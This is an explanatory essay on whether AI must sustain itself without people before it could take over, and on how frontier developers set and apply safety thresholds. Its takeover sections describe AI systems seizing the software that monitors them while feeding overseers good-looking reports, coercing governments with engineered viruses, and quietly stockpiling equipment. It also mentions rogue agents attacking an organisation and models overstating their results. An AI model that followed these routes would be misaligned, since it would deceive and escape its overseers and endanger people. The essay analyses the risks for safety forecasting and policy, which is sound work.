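That incentive is weaker further up the supply chain. Chip factories depend on thousands of chemicals and components, and perhaps nobody will bother to automate a small supplier with a few experienced staff. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover these jobs, much as language models learned coding, essay writing and history from one broad body of training data.

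The systems might also have some time to learn how to make chips, since they would only have to restart the factories before too many of their existing chips failed. At the invented 10% annual failure rate from before, about 35% of the chips would still work after ten years. But the power would have to stay on throughout, so AI might be able to keep going much longer without knowing how to make chips than without knowing how to run a grid.

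### AI that directs human workers

AI could run much of the economy well before robots could do all the physical work. It would make the decisions, and people wearing cameras and earpieces would follow its instructions without needing much expertise. Lee thinks this would be possible in theory a decade or more before robots could replace people affordably, though he hopes nobody would put up with it.

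Cotra and Lee disagree about how many people it would take to keep AI going. Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on tens of millions. She imagines that number falling to thousands, with millions of robots doing most of the work and people filling the gaps, as they do in almost fully automated factories today. Lee thinks thousands is far too low and at one point suggests tens of millions, though he isn't sure of the figure.

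His reason is that the work is spread around the world. If the systems need something from a mine in Chile, and the robots there can do only 99% of the job, somebody has to be there to do the other 1%. Somebody also has to be on hand to climb a telephone pole or crawl under a building to connect a cable. Suppose AI depends on 50,000 sites and each needs one person on duty at all times. With four people sharing the shifts at each site, that makes 200,000 workers, even if they are idle most of the day. To get down to a few thousand, the systems would have to rely on far fewer sites or move workers quickly between them.

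An AI population that had to sustain only itself could drop much of the present economy, since it wouldn't need farms or clothes. But it would have to feed and house any human workers it still needed, and the more of them it needed, the more of the ordinary economy it would have to keep.

### From human hands to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) puts these possibilities in order and explains why each stage would probably lead to the next. It is a self-described rough research note, and its numbers are guesses.

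| Stage | What does the physical work | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-directed labour | People following AI's instructions | Physical output rises about tenfold, once |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots that build more robots | The number of robots doubles in about a year at first |
| Nanotechnology | Machines on a very small scale | The number of machines could eventually double in days or weeks |

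AI-directed labour comes first because it requires only better thinking. Forethought guesses that good instructions could double each worker's output, better organisation could triple the output of firms, and people who lose office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Together, these would multiply output by twelve, which Forethought rounds to ten. The gains then run out because people can work only so fast, and companies that want more output have to build robots.

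Once robots can do all the work of making robots, their numbers can grow without more people. To estimate how quickly they could double, Forethought compares the price of a humanoid robot with the value of its work. The robot costs about $100,000. If it worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace, it would do about $240,000 worth of work a year and pay for itself in five months. Having to build new factories would slow the doubling and free AI labour would speed it up, so Forethought estimates a year or less. A separate estimate, based on the value of American factories and what they produce, also gives about a year. The figure is less certain than this agreement suggests, since Forethought gives "a few years" elsewhere in the same note. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double.

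Robots would also get easier to make with practice. Forethought expects their number to double between one and five times before the rate of growth doubles. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each. The next three would then take six months each, and the three after that would take three months each. A million robots would become 100 million in less than five years, compared with more than six and a half if every doubling took a year.

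Lee estimates that the same kind of expansion would take 10 to 20 years, much longer than Forethought's estimate, mainly because he expects robots to keep breaking and needing people. Forethought counts only from the point when robots no longer need people, and doesn't say when that will be. It expects physical automation to start later than the automation of thinking, because physical tasks are more varied and there is less data on them. It also expects physical automation to go more slowly, because a company can copy a model in moments but has to build each robot.

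### Could AI do without robots?

AI might also become self-sufficient with very few robots. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in biology laboratories to help them design tiny, partly biological machines. These machines would copy themselves, as bacteria already do within hours using common elements like carbon and oxygen. AI systems might eventually run inside the machines.

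Lee's own argument about bodies gives this idea some support. He points out that aeroplanes outdo birds in some ways, but nobody can build a machine that lands on a branch and uses as little energy as a bird. He suspects that steel and plastic may never match flesh for some jobs, because living tissue repairs itself. A designer who agreed might start with cells instead of metal.

But machines that only copy themselves can't run an industry. Bacteria can't repair an electrical transformer or make a chip, so machines like them would have to build larger machines that can, or replace chips altogether. Forethought suggests that they might follow instructions from AI, or have instincts that make them stop multiplying at some point and start building. Bacteria may be too simple for this, so Forethought also considers animals with brains. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations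 in about six weeks, so fast copying and fairly complex behaviour can go together, though nobody knows how to design a machine that combines them.

The timing is hard to put limits on because it depends on how quickly AI far smarter than any person could discover radically new technology, and no such AI exists to study. If the work needs years of experiments, intelligence may not help much. Lee thinks smart enough AI would probably find a way to keep going without people eventually, but that it might take decades. Cotra doesn't think anyone can justify a very low probability of it happening in the next ten years.

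Including this route can greatly change a forecast that considers only robots. Suppose somebody gives robots a 5% chance of making AI self-sufficient within ten years and the biological route a 20% chance. If the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 24%. Better data on robot hands and factories could improve the first estimate but would barely improve the second.

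## Must AI be able to sustain itself before it becomes dangerous?

Cotra and Lee disagree by decades about when AI could sustain itself without people. If AI couldn't cause a catastrophe before then, their forecasts would also be estimates of how long safety researchers have. Under Lee's forecast, researchers would probably have decades to work with AI that still needed people to keep it running.

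### The argument from dependence

A post on the blog of AI Impacts, the research project Grace writes for, makes the basic case. Yudkowsky had warned that losing a conflict with a very capable AI could be as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. The post replies that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died tomorrow, AI would soon stop running too. With the conclusion that hopeful readers would like to draw from it, the argument runs:

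1. AI runs on chips and power supplies that people maintain and replace.
2. If everyone died, that equipment would fail, and AI would end too.
3. An AI that tries to take over has long-term goals, so it needs to last.
4. It will therefore not kill everyone until it can do without people.
5. AI can greatly speed up safety research long before it can do without people.
6. Researchers can therefore use AI to make AI safe before it becomes dangerous.

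AI Impacts argues only for the first four steps. The fifth is plausible, since AI already does useful safety research while robots still struggle with puzzle pieces. The sixth doesn't follow, because an AI that won't kill everyone may still kill a great many people or take control of those it doesn't kill.

The post supports the second step with details about chips. It gives the working life of a GPU as five to seven years and makes the same point as Lee, that producing new ones requires unwritten knowledge. AI might be able to work out this knowledge, but it couldn't be confident of that without practice. Robots with perfect hands wouldn't remove the need for practice, since people have good hands and still have to learn a trade.

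A 2025 study of extinction risk by RAND, an American research organisation, identified a similar requirement. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). His team tried to work out how AI could kill every human using nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or climate change. They concluded that an AI would have to aim at extinction, gain control of the physical systems involved, and persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing. It would also need to be able to "survive and operate without human maintainers", as The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report.

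RAND includes the fourth requirement because even an AI that didn't care about its own future would have to keep running after most people had died in order to kill the rest. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would have to find the survivors after the people who ran its power stations had died.

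Climate change may be an exception. Some industrial gases heat the planet far more than carbon dioxide does and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them would leave people nowhere to live. Once in the air, the gases would keep heating the planet whether or not the AI was still running. But somebody would first have to make that much gas without being stopped, and the report found it unclear how AI would help.

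### Taking control and leaving people at work

The most important reply is that AI could take over without killing everyone. The Existential Risk Observatory, in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025), objects that RAND studied extinction rather than takeover. People who seize power rarely kill all their new subjects. The bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered. An AI that had gained control could cause extinction later, by any method and at any speed it chose.

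The argument relies on Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency, but she accepts this reply. She thinks AI systems would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, but that they could plausibly take over and keep firm control while people still did important physical work. Human-level systems that outnumbered people, as in Karnofsky's Cold Takes scenario, could do the same.

In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), the researcher Carl Shulman told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel how AI could take over. In his central case, AI systems break into the servers they run on and seize control of the software meant to train and monitor them. The reports people receive still look good, so companies and governments keep building chip factories, robots and automated weapons, with AI's help and for their own reasons. The systems have good reason to hide the takeover, because giant server farms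 are few and easy to find. People discover it when their largely automated army disobeys an order.

In this scenario, AI depends on people almost to the end, and people are safe from extinction during that time. But they lose control much earlier, when the software is compromised, and everything they build afterwards makes their position worse.

AI could also pay for what it needs. Shulman points out that North Korea already funds itself by stealing cryptocurrency, and an AI could use stolen money to hire people who didn't know who employed them. It might also offer advanced technology to a government that had fallen behind in AI, in exchange for workers and server farms. Patel doubts that any government would be stupid enough to accept. Shulman answers that each might fear that a rival would take the deal if it refused. He compares this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, where most of the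 forces that overthrew the Aztec empire were local peoples who resented it. The Spanish gradually subjugated those peoples as well.

An AI that still depends on people could also control them by force, then use that control to become self-sufficient. If it could kill most of humanity with an engineered virus, which requires far less equipment than a nuclear arsenal, it could deter attacks on its servers much as a nuclear power deters attacks. It could also release a virus and protect only those who surrendered. Shulman imagines it demanding that people leave it alone while it builds robots that can survive without them, and promising good treatment in return. People couldn't tell whether the promise was honest, but refusing would mean immediate death.

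### Would a takeover destroy what AI needs?

People who find dependence reassuring can answer that a takeover violent enough to succeed might ruin the economy that AI depends on. The Rotterdam figure covers only one bombing, not the rest of the invasion or the German army that was already in the country and could occupy it. A new AI ruler would start without soldiers and would need far more from its subjects than obedience. If war or disease closed a few chip-industry factories, production could stop everywhere. According to the RAND report, as quoted by The Sociable, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" in a severe pandemic.

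The threat of a virus is also weaker while AI still needs people, because carrying it out would destroy the AI along with its victims. Governments might therefore doubt the threat and refuse to give in, but they would have to be very brave. They take nuclear threats seriously, even though carrying those out would be just as ruinous for the country that made them.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* points out that weaker AI would probably have to kill a larger share of people to be confident of winning, but that sparing people may help it keep human allies through a transition. An AI barely strong enough to take over is likely to need those allies most, so there may be a range of capability in which AI could beat humanity only by killing so many people that it couldn't keep itself running. Better defences or a slower arrival of robots would widen that range.

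AI could persuade or pay people instead of using violence, but it would have to win over a lot of them. AI Impacts argues that winning over everyone with the relevant skills, across many countries, is much harder than winning over a small group chosen because its members are easy to persuade. The difficulty depends on how many people AI needs compared with how many could do the work. Suppose 20 million people have the right skills. If AI needs 10 million of them, a strike by slightly more than half would leave it short. If it needs only 20,000, one in a thousand is enough, and almost any cause can attract that many.

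AI's dependence on people therefore protects them less as automation advances, long before AI can do without them. Cotra made this point to Lee, arguing that it matters a great deal whether AI needs a million people or a thousand, because once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few people acting under threat, or a few willing defectors, could be enough.

Even a large workforce may find it hard to use its power. Workers would have to organise under surveillance, and Shulman notes that there are already enough phones, cameras and microphones for an AI to watch everyone. An AI that controlled a territory could make people carry devices that would kill them if they rebelled. He doesn't expect an insurgency to succeed in those conditions.

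Cutting off supplies that people share with AI would harm people too. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers what the United States could do about a rogue AI that had spread around the world. One option is to explode nuclear weapons above the atmosphere, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that strong coverage of the mainland United States alone would take 50 to 100 explosions. Data centre buildings might shield the computers inside, but the power grid could be badly damaged, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack. Another option, shutting down the internet, would disrupt essential services and probably wouldn't work completely.

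Either measure makes sense only if it hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to fight back. People have some leverage because they can live without electricity and AI can't. But today's cities would fare very badly without it, and an AI with shielded robots or backup copies might recover before people do. Vermeer concludes that existing technical measures are unlikely to be reliable, so preventing the situation matters most. His paper doesn't cover smaller measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, which would work better against an AI that hadn't yet spread.

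### Could AI live on what people left behind?

The second step of the argument also may not follow, because equipment doesn't all fail when its owners die, and an AI might keep running on existing machines while it learned to make new ones. Suppose everyone died and one AI as clever as a brilliant engineer was left, on a chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. Nothing it needed would have to break in the first few months. Solar panels can last 30 years. Every house on the street may contain another usable chip, and each chip the AI connected would run another copy of it. If one robot broke, another could repair it.

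A sceptic will reply that the power grid would fail within days or weeks, and the big data centres with it. The AI would have to prepare an independent supply. Many home solar systems switch off when the grid goes down, so robots would have to rewire them and add batteries, which is skilled work. If the robots could do this, the AI might have a long time to learn the harder trades.

How long depends on what runs out first. Let N be the number of machines left, n the smallest number that can do the rebuilding, and h the time in which half of the machines fail. The AI then has

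T = h × log₂(N / n)

to start making replacements. Suppose 100 million chips survive, 100,000 are enough, and half fail every five years. The AI has about 50 years. Now suppose there are 50,000 robots, the work takes at least 5,000, and half wear out every six months. It has about 20 months, unless the robots can repair one another. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why the short life of a chip may be a weaker obstacle than AI Impacts supposes. Chips are plentiful and sit still, while robots are scarce and wear out through use.

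The AI might also manage with a simpler chip industry than ours, which companies have designed to make chips cheaply. For example, it could draw circuits with a beam of electrons. This takes much simpler machines than today's best method but is far too slow to be profitable. An AI that didn't need to sell its chips could build many of these machines and accept the delay.

If all this worked, though, the AI would meet Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency, so self-sufficiency could still be necessary for an AI to survive human extinction. But AI might become self-sufficient with some solar panels, a stock of old chips and a few good robots, long before anyone had automated the economy. Forecasts that assume it takes hundreds of millions of robots could then be much too late. However, nobody has shown that any robots could do this work, and a plan with so many untested steps would be extremely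 risky.

### An AI that would not wait

The argument assumes that an AI would refuse such a gamble. AI Impacts defends this assumption by pointing out that in the usual story of AI takeover, the AI already has long-term goals. An AI without them would have less reason to protect itself, but also less reason to seize the world's resources. AI Impacts accepts that murder-suicide happens among people and could happen with AI, but denies that killing everyone is a natural route to lasting power.

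An AI can have long-term goals without each copy wanting to survive. Shulman thinks training is unlikely to produce goals that put much weight on any one copy, because developers constantly create and delete copies during training. A group of AI systems might be content if a single "seed" survived, meaning a remote site with enough equipment to rebuild industry. The seed would have to produce more parts than it lost to decay. An AI with a seed could start a war that destroyed almost everything else, including most of its own copies. Shulman admits that the seed would have to be very large unless technology improves. This possibility changes the argument less than it seems to, because a seed that can rebuild everything is self-sufficient, even if the rest of the AI population isn't.

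An AI could also misjudge what it needs. AI Impacts thinks that killing everyone before testing the necessary skills would be an unacceptable risk for an AI that cared about the future. But the agents in the summer's security incidents pursued their tasks recklessly, and the models in Epoch's research test overstated what they had achieved. An AI with the same faults might wrongly believe it could run a power grid because it had read the manuals. More capable systems may judge their own abilities better, which would make this mistake less likely as the danger grew.

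An AI may also expect to lose its chance by waiting. Shulman suggests that some systems would act early because a newer generation might replace them or people might discover them during the delay. Sotala's desperate AIs attack early for the same reason, even though they expect to lose. Fast progress strengthens this incentive because each model has less time before its successor arrives.

An AI in this position would still have little reason to cause human extinction. It could threaten people, bargain with a government or hide copies of itself, all of which would keep its workers alive. Impatience makes an early takeover attempt more likely, along with the deaths a failed attempt would cause, but it raises the chance of early extinction by less.

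### Which outcomes require self-sufficiency?

The blog post *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* distinguishes three cases that the argument treats as one. AI could kill everyone and itself without robots of its own. It could also rule the world without them, by enslaving people. It would need an independent robot industry only to rule a world without people. RAND's point about survivors qualifies the first claim, because an AI that stopped running when the power grid failed might leave some people alive.

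| Outcome | Must AI be able to do without people? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Local damage | No | Agents have already attacked real organisations from servers that people maintain |
| Mass casualties | No | One virus or cyberattack could kill millions before anyone could shut the AI down |
| Lasting control | No | People can do the physical work for pay, under threat or without knowing whom they serve |
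| Extinction that AI does not survive | Perhaps for a while | AI may have to outlast the collapse in order to reach the survivors |
| Extinction that AI survives | Yes | Nobody else would be left to supply power and replace its machines |

The argument from dependence fully holds only for the last row of the table. Carlsmith's window ends at lasting control, two rows higher, so safety researchers can't assume they have until AI becomes self-sufficient.

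If AI still depends on human workers after a takeover, it would have a practical reason to keep them fed, which may save lives for a time. Once it no longer needs them, people would need some other protection. Greenblatt's rough guess in the Redwood Research notes is that a takeover by misaligned AI would kill about half of all people on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. Much of that risk comes from industry that no longer needs people and expands until it makes the Earth unlivable. He thinks even a very slight wish to keep people alive would often prevent this, since doing so would take well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. A commenter who accepted this reasoning put the chance of AI caring even that much at no more than 10 to 15%.

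### Would anyone see it coming?

If AI has to be able to sustain itself without people before it can get rid of them, people might notice it preparing. AI Impacts thinks it would be much easier to notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid than to tell whether it was lying about its goals. Cotra likewise suggests working out how a misaligned model would become self-sufficient and watching for those steps. Even a model that tried to take over this year, while it still needed people, would probably try to become less dependent on them.

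An AI that tried to build its own industry in secret would have to hide a lot of construction. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a scenario in which an AI rules one country through a human puppet and spends about a year building robots that build more robots, partly underground. The AI's industry eventually has to approach the size of the world economy. Rival governments would probably see that much construction and could attack before it was finished.

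But AI may not have to build anything in secret, because companies want automated chip factories and robots that maintain power stations, and they will build them openly whether or not AI has hostile aims. People might even ask an AI to prove that it could reproduce its own supply chain, which AI Impacts calls an obviously dangerous request. A commenter on the AI Impacts post asked what a human finance chief at a medium-sized technology company could do to help an AI keep running without people. They could order spare chips, batteries, solar panels and a few repair robots, and describe them as insurance against power cuts. An AI with the same job could do the same, and an auditor would take the purchases as a sign that the company was cautious.

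So the physical signs mostly show how much leverage people have left, and very little about what AI intends to do. A count like the one Cotra wants, of the people whose work AI still needs, would help measure that leverage. It would probably be hard to interpret when AI needs only a few people, because she expects that nobody will be sure then whether AI could replace them.

Unauthorised activity would be more revealing, such as servers that no known customer rents, or robots that take instructions from outside the company that owns them. Somebody would still have to work out who is responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials facing a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and one of their main needs was to establish who was behind it. OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack, which suggests that identifying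 the culprit could take days even when the evidence is on the company's own computers.

The earliest and most important sign may appear in software. If Shulman is right, people lose when AI gains control of the software that monitors it, which could happen while every factory still has a full human staff. He thinks the chip supply chain protects people mainly because governments can regulate it before then, restricting who builds the most powerful systems while the chips still come from a few known companies. Governments that waited for clear proof that AI could sustain itself would lose that chance. Cotra describes a later stage, when every country relies on a fully automated military. By then, she writes, it would be trivial for AI systems to take over if they wanted to.

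## How are thresholds set, and would developers stop at one?

The largest AI developers have published safety policies that define dangerous levels of capability, called thresholds, and describe what the company will do if its AI reaches them. In principle, such a policy could alert a developer while AI was useful for safety research but still too weak to take over, and make the developer slow down. But in 2026 Anthropic and outside experts disagreed about whether the company had crossed one of its thresholds, and under its current policy, crossing it would not have obliged the company to stop.

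### From a danger to a rule

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) shows the usual method. The company starts with a way AI could lead to severe harm, such as helping someone carry out a major cyberattack, and works out the minimum abilities a model would need for it. These define a "critical capability level". The company then designs "early warning evaluations" to estimate how close a model is to that level. It sets an alert threshold slightly lower, so that a model is unlikely to pass the critical level between two rounds of testing. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company draws up a response, usually better protection against theft and tighter limits on how people can use the model.

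How much lower the alert threshold has to be depends on the pace of progress. Suppose a company tests its models every six months and the ability in question doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizon does. Between tests, the ability can grow by a factor of

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

so the alarm has to go off at less than a third of the dangerous level. If the ability doubled every seven months, a little over half would be enough. Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold buffer. The company dropped that figure in 2024, explaining that the science of testing wasn't mature enough to say how large a buffer should be.

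A company that tests whether terrorists could misuse its model has to allow for terrorists who try harder than its testers did. Google DeepMind doesn't expect anyone to try much harder at AI research than it does, so it can also use its own rate of progress as evidence of whether its models have reached a threshold for AI research. This evidence is better than a benchmark in one way, because real work includes everything a benchmark leaves out. But a company can measure a speed-up only after AI has been speeding up its work for some time, so the warning may come late.

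### What the companies watch for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that took effect on July 8, 2026, sets thresholds for AI research and for sabotage by misaligned AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels, High and Critical, for each danger it tracks.

| Company | Thresholds for AI research | Thresholds for AI acting against people |
|---|---|---|
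| Anthropic | Models could replace all of its researchers and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or progress has doubled and AI is plausibly a large part of the reason | AI has enough access, independence and skill at deception that it could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely through sabotage |
| Google DeepMind | Use of AI has made progress substantially faster than it was historically. At a higher level, AI could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The company can't rule out that a model could evade basic oversight and significantly undermine human control |
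| OpenAI | High: the model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer. Critical: AI research is fully automated, or a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | No tracked threshold for autonomous replication |

The same speed-up can cross one company's threshold but not another's. Suppose AI has doubled a developer's pace of progress. That developer has probably passed Google DeepMind's lower level, which contains no number, and is right at Anthropic's threshold, but is still far from the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical level. A low threshold gives more time to prepare, but it may be crossed when there is little danger, and people may learn to ignore it. By the time a developer reaches a fivefold threshold, progress is already accelerating and very little time is left to prepare.

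### Why Anthropic dropped replication

Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, a model that reached the threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation would automatically have triggered stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which called only for more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it had chosen replication mainly to have some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that the abilities it first had in mind didn't require the next level of safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for AI research. The current policy has no threshold for replication.

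OpenAI made a similar choice. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company put autonomous replication and sandbagging in a separate group of research categories, for dangers it doesn't yet understand well or know how to test. However, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes loss of control among its risk tiers.

Anthropic's reasoning is sensible but incomplete. A model that can copy itself to a rented server is a serious threat only if the copies survive, whereas faster AI research makes every other danger arrive sooner. But a threshold for AI research can miss a rogue deployment, since agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in July don't need to speed up research to carry out an attack.

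The thresholds for hacking didn't settle that case either. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.6 as High for hacking, and Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) discussed whether the attack meant the model had reached Critical. Critical may have required a worse kind of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, argued that if this attack didn't count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

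OpenAI announced, based on test results and expert opinion, that it "cannot rule out" Critical hacking ability in a newer model. This standard is more cautious than waiting for proof, and easier to apply. After an incident like July's, few people could honestly have ruled the ability out.

### The dispute over a factor of two

Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" looks unusually precise because it includes a number. Progress must be twice as fast as the company would expect without much help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI was contributing much. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

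The policy explains the doubling with an example. Suppose that in a normal year training compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, for growth of

9 × 9 = 81

If training compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient (3 × 3 × 3). That is three years of improvement at the normal rate in one year, which matches the top of Cotra's estimate.

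Under the July revision, AI also doesn't cross the threshold if it only makes up for a slowdown. If progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, and AI brings it back to normal, then AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been. Anthropic doesn't count this because it wants to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, and in this case the pace might stay flat. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

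A month later, Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) for August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe research was moving twice as fast.

METR had access to a less confident private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

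The public statement that the factor was "not yet" two may have been accurate, but it was misleading, because readers would have assumed the factor was still some way below two. Nothing about the danger changes between 1.97 and 2.03, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely.

In November, METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. That week, Cotra compared METR's report with the wording of the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic had just told investors, in the document companies file before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That statement doesn't contradict the August report, because it came three months later. It is also weak evidence by itself, because companies use these filings to list almost anything that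 might happen.

### Measurement, judgement and redaction

Even before anyone considers the danger, the answer depends partly on the choice of baseline and the policy's wording. METR's main estimate, a factor of 1.9, compares recent progress with the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy calls for a comparison with the fastest sustained pace. If Anthropic's fastest earlier stretch was 20% faster than its average, the factor falls to about 1.6. The policy counts a doubling that the company either observes or expects, so on a strict reading, a company that confidently expects to reach double the pace has already met that part of the test.

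Somebody then has to judge the cause and the future trend. Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. Brinsa reports that the officer, Sam McCandlish, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. The estimate therefore depends on the judgement of people whose company would face more scrutiny if the estimate were higher.

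Redaction determines who can check the developers' judgement. The public learned of the doubts in the private report only because METR had read it and was free to describe them. METR worked from records and interviews, without trying the unreleased models, and warned that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But Anthropic's fear of speeding up other developers reflects a real dilemma, because publishing the best evidence of a dangerous acceleration might cause more of it.

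METR, an outside reviewer, agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk from automated research was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied heavily on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion mostly because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

Other companies may have similar problems that outsiders have not been able to look for. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that in OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked danger without an outside evaluator. Government institutes or private testers had examined the model for biological and hacking risks. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that company's policy, likewise finds that the policy relies on internal judgement with limited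 outside accountability.

### Would other measures work better?

Developers can set thresholds without relying on one estimate of a company's overall pace. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer and colleagues, 2025) proposes safeguards for two situations. Once AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development, developers should understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, be able to detect agents that misuse computing power, and quickly tell their governments about new catastrophic risks. Once AI could rapidly improve itself to a catastrophic level of ability, developers should also have security strong enough to stop people or AI systems from stealing their most important software.

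The first threshold is easier to apply, because a company doesn't need to work out whether progress has sped up by a factor of 1.8 or 2.1 to see that agents are doing much of its research. The second is harder, because it depends on what a model could do if someone stole it and let it improve itself.

Companies could also track signs of automation that don't show up in test scores:

- how researchers divide their time between doing work and supervising AI
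- how much of the research budget goes on computing power instead of salaries
- how often AI systems evade or subvert oversight
- whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research

Each has a weakness. Spending on computing power also rises when chips get more expensive, and a fall in reported incidents may mean that AI has got better at hiding them. But if researchers have almost stopped writing code, spend most of their day checking agents and can't keep up, their company should know that something important has changed, even without a precise factor.

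The last sign is the most useful for deciding whether AI will help with safety in time, but none of the three companies has a threshold for it.

### What happens after a company crosses

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next threshold.

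Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz criticises the new version for abandoning earlier commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Karnofsky, who had described how human-level AI could defeat humanity, argued for the changes. He thought such specific commitments had been a mistake and ambitious goals would work better.

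Crossing the dramatic acceleration threshold now leads mainly to more security work, closer monitoring and more outside review. Anthropic plans to keep records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. An outside expert must review a nearly complete version of a risk report if the public version leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. METR had already done much of this kind of review for the August report, so admitting that the threshold had been crossed might have changed little in practice.

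Google DeepMind's policy doesn't stop development either. If a model reaches one of the policy's AI research levels, the company has to decide that the remaining risk is acceptable before releasing the model or using it internally in high-risk ways. The policy explicitly exempts further development from this requirement.

OpenAI's policy is stricter on this point. If a model in development reaches Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, even if it never plans to release the model. But the Critical level for AI research is so high that a company could reach it very late. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* also argues that OpenAI never defines which safeguards would be good enough.

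### Saving the pause

If a developer can afford only one pause, Carlsmith would save it for the window. Suppose a company can stop capabilities research for 90 days. Before AI is any help, its safety researchers get 90 days' worth of work done. With a tenfold uplift, and progress growing with the square root of labour as in Cotra's model, they get

90 × √10 ≈ 285

days' worth. If checking and experiments hold them back so much that progress grows only with the fourth root, they get 160.

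A late pause also sets a company back further. If AI has doubled the pace of capabilities research, a company that stops for 90 days falls behind by 180 days of progress at the old pace. Its rivals and investors will also be keener to continue at that point. Safety researchers would gain more from a later pause, but the company may be less willing to go through with it.

The company also has to recognise the right moment to pause. A dramatic acceleration in AI research would be a good signal, because the same AI can probably speed up safety research too. A developer could therefore use the danger threshold to decide when to start its pause and move AI labour into safety. But the dispute over 1.97 shows how easily a company can conclude that it hasn't quite reached the threshold. If it concludes this every few months while the pace doubles again, it may have no time left to use the pause.

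### The reason to continue

Competitors give every developer a reason not to stop. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It therefore promises to delay a highly capable model in only two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

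Neither is likely in a close race. Suppose three companies are within a month or two of each other and all follow the first rule. None has a clear lead, so none stops, even if all three believe the next step is dangerous. If one gets four months ahead, it can pause for up to four months. The second rule needs information that is hard to get, since competitors keep their best models and many of their safety problems private.

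The argument about competitors has some merit. Yudkowsky also argues that a careful company can't save the world by itself, because somebody else will build what it doesn't. A company that fell far behind would also have less influence over its rivals. But the argument about competitors gives a company the same reason to continue at any risk of catastrophe, whether 1% or 30%, as long as it believes its rivals are worse.

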